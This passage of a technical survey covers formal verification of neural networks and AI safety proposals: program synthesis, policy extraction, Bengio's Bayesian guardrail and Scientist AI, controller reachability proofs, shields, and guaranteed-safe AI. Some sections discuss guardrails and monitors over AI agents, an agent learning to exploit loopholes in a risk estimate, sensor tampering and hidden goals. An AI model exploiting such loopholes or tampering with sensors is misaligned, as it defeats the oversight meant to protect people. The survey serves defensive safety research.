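A reading can even predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool for finding circuits in ordinary networks, using a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The tool replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. A proof about the shortcuts would still apply to the model if someone had proved that the two agree on every input, but agreement on tests alone is not enough.

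Sparse weights may still help verifiers. A neuron with three connections has far fewer uncertainties to add up than one with thousands, though its remaining weights may be larger. A developer could test this by running a verifier on a network trained to have sparse weights.

### Transformers as programs

Another approach uses a programming language with exact rules to describe what transformers compute. In one such language, C-RASP, a program reads a sequence from left to right, counts how often certain conditions have been true so far, and compares the counts. Researchers conjecture that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks on which transformers still work when inputs are longer than those in training.

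Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a four-line program that checks whether brackets match. It counts opening brackets, counts closing brackets, and notes a violation wherever there are more closing than opening ones. It accepts a sequence if the final counts are equal and there has never been a violation. For the sequence [ ] ] [ it computes:

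| Bracket read | Opening so far | Closing so far | Violations so far | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| [ | 2 | 2 | 1 | no |

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and check them with an existing verifier, Kind2. Kind2 can prove that two programs agree on all sequences of any length, or find a sequence on which they differ. Most neural network verifiers handle only inputs of a fixed size. But for sequences of unlimited length the problem is undecidable in general, so Kind2 can't settle every case.

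The programs come from a random search. It starts with a program, changes one rule at a time, and usually keeps a change if the program then classifies more examples correctly or becomes simpler. It sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. For matching brackets, the search alone found a program that classified 99.5% of the test sequences correctly.

Jiang and colleagues combined the search with Kind2 to get a proof. They supplied a correct program as the specification and searched for a smaller one that does the same thing. Whenever Kind2 found a sequence on which the two programs differed, they added it to the examples and searched again. For matching brackets, this took 21 rounds and just over a minute, and the resulting program is correct for sequences of every length. The method succeeded within five minutes on 15 of 18 small tasks. When the specification was partial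 and examples supplied the rest, it succeeded on 11.

In this case people can read the model and have a proof about it, but the tasks are tiny. They involve patterns in sequences built from a small alphabet, such as whether a sequence contains more a's than b's. For some of them, training a transformer the size of GPT-2 took up to several hours, so the search is a practical alternative at this scale. C-RASP can't express some simple tasks, such as checking whether the number of a's is even, and the best program the search found for that task was right on less than 80% of the training examples.

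The proofs also apply only to the programs. Jiang and colleagues searched for the programs directly rather than deriving them from trained transformers, because existing translations into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers. Other researchers have restricted a transformer's architecture and weights before training so that it can be read as a program in a related language, but Jiang and colleagues know of no such restriction for C-RASP.

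## Could programs or probabilistic models replace the neural network?

Jiang and colleagues searched for their programs from scratch. Other researchers train a neural network, extract a program from it and run that program instead. Training still finds the solution, but a proof has to cover only the program. A more ambitious proposal is to weigh explicit theories about the world and block any action that would be too dangerous if a plausible theory were true.

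### From a network to a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons between one input and a fixed cutoff, such as "is the car ahead closer than 20 metres?" *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a tree from a network trained to act in a game or control a machine. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes the procedure:

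1. Let the latest tree act, and record the situations it gets into. (The first round uses the network itself.)
2. Label each situation with the action the network would have chosen, and add it to the earlier data.
3. Draw a sample in which situations appear more often if a bad action there would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The first step matters because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided. The third uses more of the tree's limited size for important decisions. If the worst action loses 50 points in one situation and 1 point in another, VIPER samples the first situation 50 times as often.

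Each path through a tree ends in a leaf, which assigns one action to a box of inputs. To prove that a tree never outputs "accelerate" when the car ahead is within 10 metres, a verifier only has to check that no box with that action includes such a distance. A tree with at most ten comparisons on each path has at most 1,024 leaves, whereas 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states.

Trees become large when a decision depends on several inputs together. Suppose the right rule is "turn left if x₁ > x₂", with both inputs between 0 and 1. A single neuron can compute x₁ − x₂, but a tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If it cuts the square into n vertical strips and splits each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, it has 2n leaves and is wrong on 1/(4n) of the square. An error of 1% takes 50 leaves, and 0.1% takes 500.

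VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier method, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they don't achieve the best performance for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the trees can have too many nodes for people to work through. VIPER also requires a fixed list of possible actions, so it can choose between "left" and "right" but can't set an exact steering angle.

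### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks. Suppose such a network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its internal state is a list of decimal numbers, but these may cluster around two points, one for "even" and one for "odd". The method, called MIPS, represents states by whole numbers, which turns the network into a table of states and transitions. It then looks for a formula that reproduces the table, which in this case could be

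new state = (old state + input) mod 2.

This program is easy to prove correct for sequences of every length, because its state is correct at the start and stays correct after each new item. Verifying recurrent networks is undecidable in general, but if a program has n states and its specification is a similar machine with m states, a verifier needs to examine at most n × m pairs of states.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write programs for them, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are far better programmers, so this comparison is weak evidence of what AI systems can write today. Unlike these models, MIPS uses no human-written code as training data, so it could in principle find algorithms that nobody has published.

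An error in the extraction can't invalidate a proof about the program, because the program replaces the network and makes the decisions. At worst, the program performs badly or fails verification. This is an advantage over explanations of a network, which may not accurately describe the system people use.

Extraction is harder for larger tasks. A state that records 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to list in a table, so the extractor must find a formula from a tiny sample of the transitions. A network trained on a messy task also may not have clearly separated states.

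### Programs written by AI systems

An AI system can also write the program directly, and the program's correctness then no longer depends on the AI system's weights. For example, developers built the verifier Vibecheck with Claude Code, but its verdicts depend on its code, not on Claude. Replacing a learned component in this way works best for precisely specified tasks, such as sorting a list or calculating a tax bill.

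This approach has not worked well for recognising objects in images. Rules about particular pixels are nearly useless, because shifting an image by even one pixel changes so many values. Researchers who want readable policies for video games therefore often start with a neural network that finds the objects in each image, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes. As with a concept bottleneck, a proof about the program that uses the network's output doesn't cover the network itself. If the network misses a pedestrian, even a program proven correct will respond as if the road were empty.

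Open-ended conversation is difficult for similar reasons. A program can handle a fixed set of requests, but people can phrase the same request in countless ways, and nobody has a formal definition of a good answer.

The history of AI is also evidence against replacing networks. For decades, researchers built systems for vision, speech and translation from hand-written rules and features, and learned systems overtook them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, all five of a neural network's guesses were wrong on about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the best competitor, which used hand-designed features. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from cases like these that methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge.

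This objection applies less to extraction, where the network learns the algorithm in training and no person has to write it. AI systems can also write much longer programs than people can, so their programs may not have the limits of hand-written rules. Rudin's examples suggest that a few simple rules can match an opaque model on tables of meaningful data. But none of this shows that a program could match a neural network at vision or conversation and still be easy to verify.

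### Does the complexity just move into the program?

A neural network is already a program. Writing out its sums and ReLUs as a long list of instructions would leave it just as hard to verify. Trees and small state machines are easier to verify only because they have fewer cases, and a program that matched a large network's abilities might have as many as the network does.

Advocates can reply that a proof does not require anyone to read the whole program. A verifier can check a tree with 100,000 leaves in moments, even though no person could follow it. Programmers can also divide a program into parts, each with its own specification. As with an additive model, a verifier can then check each part separately instead of every combination of cases, but it must also prove that the parts' specifications together imply the overall one.

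Replacing the neural network works only if the task divides into parts whose behaviour someone can specify. People still have to understand the overall specification, and no such specification exists for perception or conversation.

### Bounding harm under many theories

A probabilistic model can express uncertainty about the world that an ordinary program leaves out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use one as a guardrail, which checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail considers many theories about how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it according to how well the theory predicts the data:

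P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

Suppose three theories remain, and the system proposes an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 4.3%, but if B is true, the real chance is 30%. The guardrail therefore uses the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory as its bound. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.05, A and B are plausible and the bound is 30%. With α = 0.01, C is also plausible and the bound rises to 90%.

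Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the real chance of harm never exceeds this bound, for any action at any time. The true theory can look implausible after a run of misleading data, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, it is on the list of plausible theories, and the highest estimate on the list can't be lower than its own.

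The guarantee does not require the data to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, which matters for an agent because its actions affect what it observes. With independent draws, a simpler rule eventually works: use the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem behind this simpler rule doesn't establish how much data is enough.

### What the bound assumes

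The true theory must be on the list from the start. If it isn't, the theories that best fit the data may still be badly wrong about harm. Two theories of a chemical plant could predict its daily operation equally well but differ only about what happens when someone opens a valve that has always been closed.

The true theory also needs enough prior probability. Suppose it takes 100 bits to write down and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A guarantee with 95% confidence then requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². A false theory that starts with a probability of one half stays on the list until about 200 observations have each halved its odds relative to the true one. If the data never distinguish the two, the false theory stays on the list permanently, and the guardrail may block harmless actions indefinitely.

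Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. The rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories. With this prior, the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below about 0.001. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the player collected little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates.

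The theorem bounds the risk of a single action. Small risks add up over many actions, so a long-running system needs a much stricter limit on each action or a separate bound on the total risk.

Defining harm creates another difficulty. A theory about actual harm and a theory about the harm that sensors record make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensors, so they cannot be distinguished using data collected before then. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories on its list. It can then block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm.

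### The neural network returns

A computer can exactly update the probabilities of 1,024 theories, but not of every theory that might explain the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate these probabilities. The theorem then no longer covers the number the guardrail uses, unless someone also proves a limit on the network's error. Proving that limit is a neural network verification problem, and it is harder than proving local robustness because the correct probabilities are unknown.

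These errors are more dangerous when an agent looks for actions the guardrail will accept, because the agent, like an attacker who chooses prompts, needs to find only one mistake. Bengio and colleagues list among their open questions the possibility that an agent could learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

### A safety case for Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop this idea into a system called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that suitable training is very unlikely to give the Predictor hidden goals.

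The training data present measurements as facts but most text only as a record that someone wrote it, so the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. This distinction is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, since such rewards could teach it to influence the outcomes it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

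A separate program decides whether to release each answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer.

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set limit despite the guardrail. It groups possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact Bayesian ones, and proves that

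P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

The proof is only a few lines long because nearly all of the argument is in the assumptions. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. R also covers groups with very low loss. Random, untrained networks almost never belong to these groups, so sampling such networks reveals little about R. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors at each level of loss, but acknowledge that this search could refute, but not confirm, a claim that R is small.

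They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, it would require a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a single flaw, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, R would be at least 0.001.

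The definition of "dangerous" uses probabilities from the exact Bayesian model rather than real-world probabilities, so the guarantee can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". Bengio sounds more confident in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he says he is more convinced than ever that "completely trustworthy" machines are possible.

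A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, an earlier presentation of Scientist AI, objected that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself and could end up with the equivalent of goals. The 2026 paper replies that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and that a hidden goal would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training never rewards. This makes hidden goals less likely, but the argument's strength again depends on C and R.

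Some predictions also affect their own accuracy. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, customers may withdraw their money and cause one, while a reassuring forecast could be equally accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in this design, the program around the Predictor has to choose between such forecasts. Bengio and colleagues require that program to follow explicit rules that people can audit.

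### What LawZero has built

LawZero began with 15 employees and $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). LawZero (2026) announced that in July 2026 it received computing resources from Nvidia to train and test core components at scale. Two months later, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero says is "to develop a fundamentally new form of advanced" AI.

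LawZero's published work is mostly theoretical so far. The safety case sets out what the method for separating facts from claims must achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm. LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models, which could often detect and locate disturbances that researchers had introduced into their internal numerical values.

Scientist AI may avoid the usual disadvantage of hand-built systems because it still learns from large amounts of text. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could retain the predictive abilities of a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, but they have not tested this. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will initially be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such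 a guardrail with independent verification and operational controls.

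## Can a network that controls a machine be proved safe?

Engineers have good equations for carts, cars and aircraft, whereas nobody can write down the theory of the whole world that LawZero's guardrail needs. When a small network steers one of these machines, researchers can prove what the machine will do as well as what the network will output. These are the field's strongest guarantees about events in the world, but they hold only as far as the equations describe the machine accurately.

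Take a cart on a rail, at position x, whose target is x = 0. A network sets its velocity:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

This always equals −x, so the cart moves back towards the target. Suppose the network reads the position every half second and holds its output in between. The next position is then x + 0.5u = 0.5x, and a cart that starts within a metre of the target is within a millimetre of it after ten readings.

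Proving that u always points towards the target would not be enough. If the network held its output for three seconds, the next position would be x + 3u = −2x, so the cart would overshoot and double its distance from the target each time. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues therefore distinguish static properties, which concern a single output, from properties of the feedback loop, which concern sequences of states.

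### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the machine could enter next, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the machine is safe for the period covered.

The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, interval bounds put each ReLU between 0 and 1, u between −1 and 1, and the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the bounds on the position grow to about ±58 metres. Straight-line bounds on the ReLUs are tighter because they preserve the link between u and x. They give ±0.75 after one step and about ±0.06 after ten.

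Most machines also move according to differential equations, which a verifier has to solve for a whole set of starting points at once. A common method encloses the solutions in a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers its error. The tool CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds on the network.

### What the tools can prove

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on twelve benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons. A selection shows the range of results:

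| Machine | State variables | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 second | Three tools proved it |
| Car with adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 seconds | Two tools proved it for an ordinary controller, four for one trained to be robust |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
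| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 seconds | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 40 seconds | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the car behind must keep a safe distance that grows with its own speed. Each tool completed the proof in about three seconds or less. The quadrotor benchmark was much harder. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

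The number of state variables does not explain every failure. The pole has only four, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the errors build up with each repetition. The spacecraft also has four, and its simulated flights look stable, but the set CORA computes grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, which sets a speed limit that is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft.

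The airplane is different because its controller is actually unsafe. From one permitted starting state, the airplane leaves its allowed region within 0.7 seconds.

Training can make these proofs easier, as it does for image classifiers. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

Whether the pendulum's network meets its specification depends on how the machine is modelled. Three tools modelled the network as updating its output every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification.

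### Proofs without a time limit

None of these proofs covers more than 40 seconds, but a car has to be safe on a trip of any length. A Lyapunov function removes the time limit. It assigns a number V to every state, much like an energy, and has to meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V falls along every path the machine can take, except at the target itself.

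Suppose the cart's network reacts continuously, so that x′ = −x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Take V = x². Then

V′ = 2x·x′ = −2x²,

which is negative everywhere except at zero. V therefore keeps falling towards zero, and the cart approaches its target from any starting point. The argument doesn't require anyone to solve the equation. For more complicated machines, the conditions may hold only in a region where V is below some limit c. That is enough, because a machine that starts in the region can't leave it while V is falling.

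The method can also handle disturbances. If wind adds an unknown velocity w between −0.5 and 0.5, then V′ = −2x² + 2xw, which is negative whenever the cart is more than half a metre from the target. The cart may never reach the target, but it will eventually stay within about half a metre of it.

A barrier certificate proves that a machine never enters an unsafe set. It is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. For the machine to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, which the last condition rules out. If the cart starts within 1 metre of the target and everything beyond 2 metres is unsafe, B = x² − 2 works, because B′ = −4 wherever B = 0.

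### Certificates that a network has learned

For most machines nobody knows a suitable V or B, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Training can make the conditions hold at the sampled states, but a verifier has to check all the others. Researchers combine the controller, the machine's equations and V into one large network that computes

V(x) − V(next state).

Proving that this output is positive throughout a region is an ordinary verification problem that no longer involves time. For the cart with half-second readings, V could be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The output is then |x|/2, which is zero at the target, so the verifier must exclude a small region around it.

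VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. The first, cersyve, contains 12 learned safety certificates for machines with two to six state variables. To prove a certificate valid, the verifier has to show that the certified set contains no unsafe state and that the machine can't leave the set, and it has to show this for an entire bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 problems in the 2026 results (Ladner et al.), up from one in 2025 (Kaulen et al.). Six of the certificates were valid and six had counterexamples, so training alone is weak evidence that a certificate is valid.

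The second benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The combined network has only 275 parameters. The benchmark also replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

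### Shields and safe envelopes

Engineers can also guard a machine against unsafe actions without proving anything about the network that controls it. A shield checks every action the network proposes and replaces any that would take the machine out of a set of states that engineers have proved safe.

Suppose a car is catching up with another at v metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so the safe set contains the states in which the gap is larger than that. At v = 10, the gap must be larger than 10 metres. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, keeping the same speed shortens the gap by 1 metre before the next decision. The shield allows this when the gap is 12 metres but brakes when it is 10.5, because the gap would otherwise fall below 10. Full braking always keeps the car inside the safe set, so the cars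 never collide, whatever the network outputs.

A shield works for networks of any size, but it depends on accurate measurements and needs a safe alternative action in every state. If it intervenes often, the machine loses much of the performance that engineers chose the network for.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, move this check to before deployment. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

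1. Prove with a theorem prover that every controller that obeys certain rules is safe forever. These rules, known as a control envelope, may permit many actions in the same state.
2. Derive from the envelope a formula that determines which actions are allowed in each state.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that, in every state of the safe set, the network chooses an allowed action.

If the third step succeeds, the safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit. The network verifier doesn't have to track the car's motion, because the first step already accounts for the physics.

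The allowed actions often depend on nonlinear formulas such as v²/10, and in 2024 standard verifiers accepted only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues approximate these formulas with linear ones and then check each apparent counterexample exactly. A ReLU network is linear around any such counterexample, so the exact check involves only the network's few inputs. The method took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a cruise-control network or list all its failures. In another test, a network steering an airship performed very well on average, but the method showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

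Standard verifiers have since begun to handle such constraints. VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems, and α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. But Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one of α,β-CROWN's proofs conflicts with their results.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have used reachability analysis and VerSAILLE on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network handles the situations that follow one previous advisory. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

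In the ARCH-COMP version, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends towards its altitude. The task for the verification tools is to prove that the vertical distance stays above 100 feet for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the property holds for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer, the property holds only for 19.5. Neither result covers a pilot who varies the choice. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when the violations occur, so these are not near-collisions.

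Teuber and colleagues checked larger networks, with 270 ReLUs each, against an envelope that other researchers had proved safe. They assumed that the intruder flies level, and they covered relative heights of up to 8,000 feet. Two of the eight networks, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", were safe for unlimited time. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network follows an instruction to climb with an instruction to descend, which causes an avoidable near-collision six seconds later.

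The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search with intruders that climb or descend also found counterexamples for both of the networks proved safe, so none of the eight is safe in general. The lists of unsafe regions are still useful, since engineers can use them to decide what to retrain or where a backup controller should take over.

### What makes these proofs possible

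All these machines have few state variables, so a verifier can divide the state space into boxes. The networks are also small. Teuber and colleagues considered a network with 270 ReLUs to be at the frontier of verification for properties that cover the whole input space.

The equations of motion are also known, although a proof may simplify them. For example, the cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, which real drivers don't do.

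Finally, the unsafe states are easy to define. Fink and colleagues give the example of a temperature that must never exceed 60°C, which translates directly into a set of states. Even so, they expect that safety engineers, control engineers and verification experts at CERN, where networks may help to regulate cooling towers, will need several rounds to agree on a precise specification.

### Controllers that use a camera

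Most of these advantages are lost when the network's input comes from a camera. The input is then thousands of pixel values, and no equation predicts exactly what the camera will record from a given position.

One solution is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and the controller steers according to that image. Together the two networks have about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. The task is to prove that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear function, which can then replace both networks in a reachability analysis. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for 59 of 60 problems and found a counterexample for the other.

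These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Two numbers can't represent every shadow, puddle or worn marking on a taxiway, so the proofs may not cover a real photograph. To rule this out, someone would have to prove that the generator can produce every image the camera might record. That would require a formal description of how the world looks, which nobody has.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, instead uses three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how much each pixel can change when the camera moves slightly. In 93 of 100 problems, α,β-CROWN proved that a classifier keeps its label throughout such a movement. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in ten microseconds.

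## What would it take to guarantee that a general AI system is safe?

Proofs about carts, cars and aircraft depend on known equations of motion and a clear definition of the unsafe states. A general AI system might write software, run a laboratory or advise a government, and no set of equations covers everything it could affect. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want developers of powerful AI systems to guarantee limits on the harm those systems could do, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict safety standards.

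### A specification, a world model and a verifier

The "guaranteed safe AI" framework has three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, and a verifier checks the actions against both. The system can take only actions that pass this check. The framework doesn't require analysing the system's weights, so it avoids the size limits of neural network verification.

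A policy π chooses each action based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

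The model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the exact odds. Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to switch off a cooling pump, and experts can say only that the chance of overheating is between 0.1% and 0.5%. The verifier has to use 0.5%. It would approve the action if the limit on that chance were 1% and reject it if the limit were 0.2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale, according to how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it:

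| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | An opaque trained simulator | The overall impressions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models from science | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
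| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully checked | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | An automated search for failures, based on outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules whose parts AI systems wrote and people checked | The same search, also using internal states |
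| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A proved bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

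They consider only verifiers at level 8 or above to be strong enough. A system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its social surroundings more loosely. Their formal definition is more permissive than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it also allows estimates that would become correct only with unlimited computation.

They argue that testing alone can't meet this standard, partly because the spread of powerful AI will create situations that no test anticipated. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

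Another option is to extract a readable policy from the AI system and prove that policy safe, but this may be harder than building a readable world model. The rules of chess, for instance, are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

The framework also includes a monitor in case the world model is wrong. The monitor compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded a programme to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

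### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who also helped write the framework paper, make a stronger proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They want to make dangerous actions impossible no matter who controls the AI system. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that "impossible" here means impossible under the laws of physics.

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s:

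1. People write down formal rules that a program must obey.
2. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it obeys them.
3. A small program, the proof checker, checks every step of the proof.
4. The hardware runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Nobody has to trust the AI system, because a false proof fails the check. In a comment on a review of the proposal, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro mentions a 350-line Python checker that can check 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

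"Provable contracts" extend the idea from programs to drones, laboratory equipment and the chips that run AI. A secure chip in each device checks a formal condition before the device acts, and additional contracts control who can change the rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property can't be proved, some situation consistent with the axioms violates it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find that situation.

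The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that a proof exists, and the proof may be far too long to find. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence of danger. A violation that is consistent with the axioms may also be impossible in reality. If the axioms describe a laboratory's computers but not its locked doors, the violation could be a burglary that the doors would prevent. If the axioms wrongly state that the doors are always locked, a valid proof of safety might not rule out a real burglary.

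The review also raises a practical problem. Training a neural network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, which the proposed chips would not allow. Developers would first have to prove that nothing harmful could escape from the training run.

### What would a safe DNA synthesiser require?

Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use an AI system to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. Provable contracts could block each of these steps. For the DNA synthesiser, the machine that builds DNA strands to order, the difficulty depends on which rule the contract enforces:

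| Rule | What the machine must check | What someone must model |
|---|---|---|
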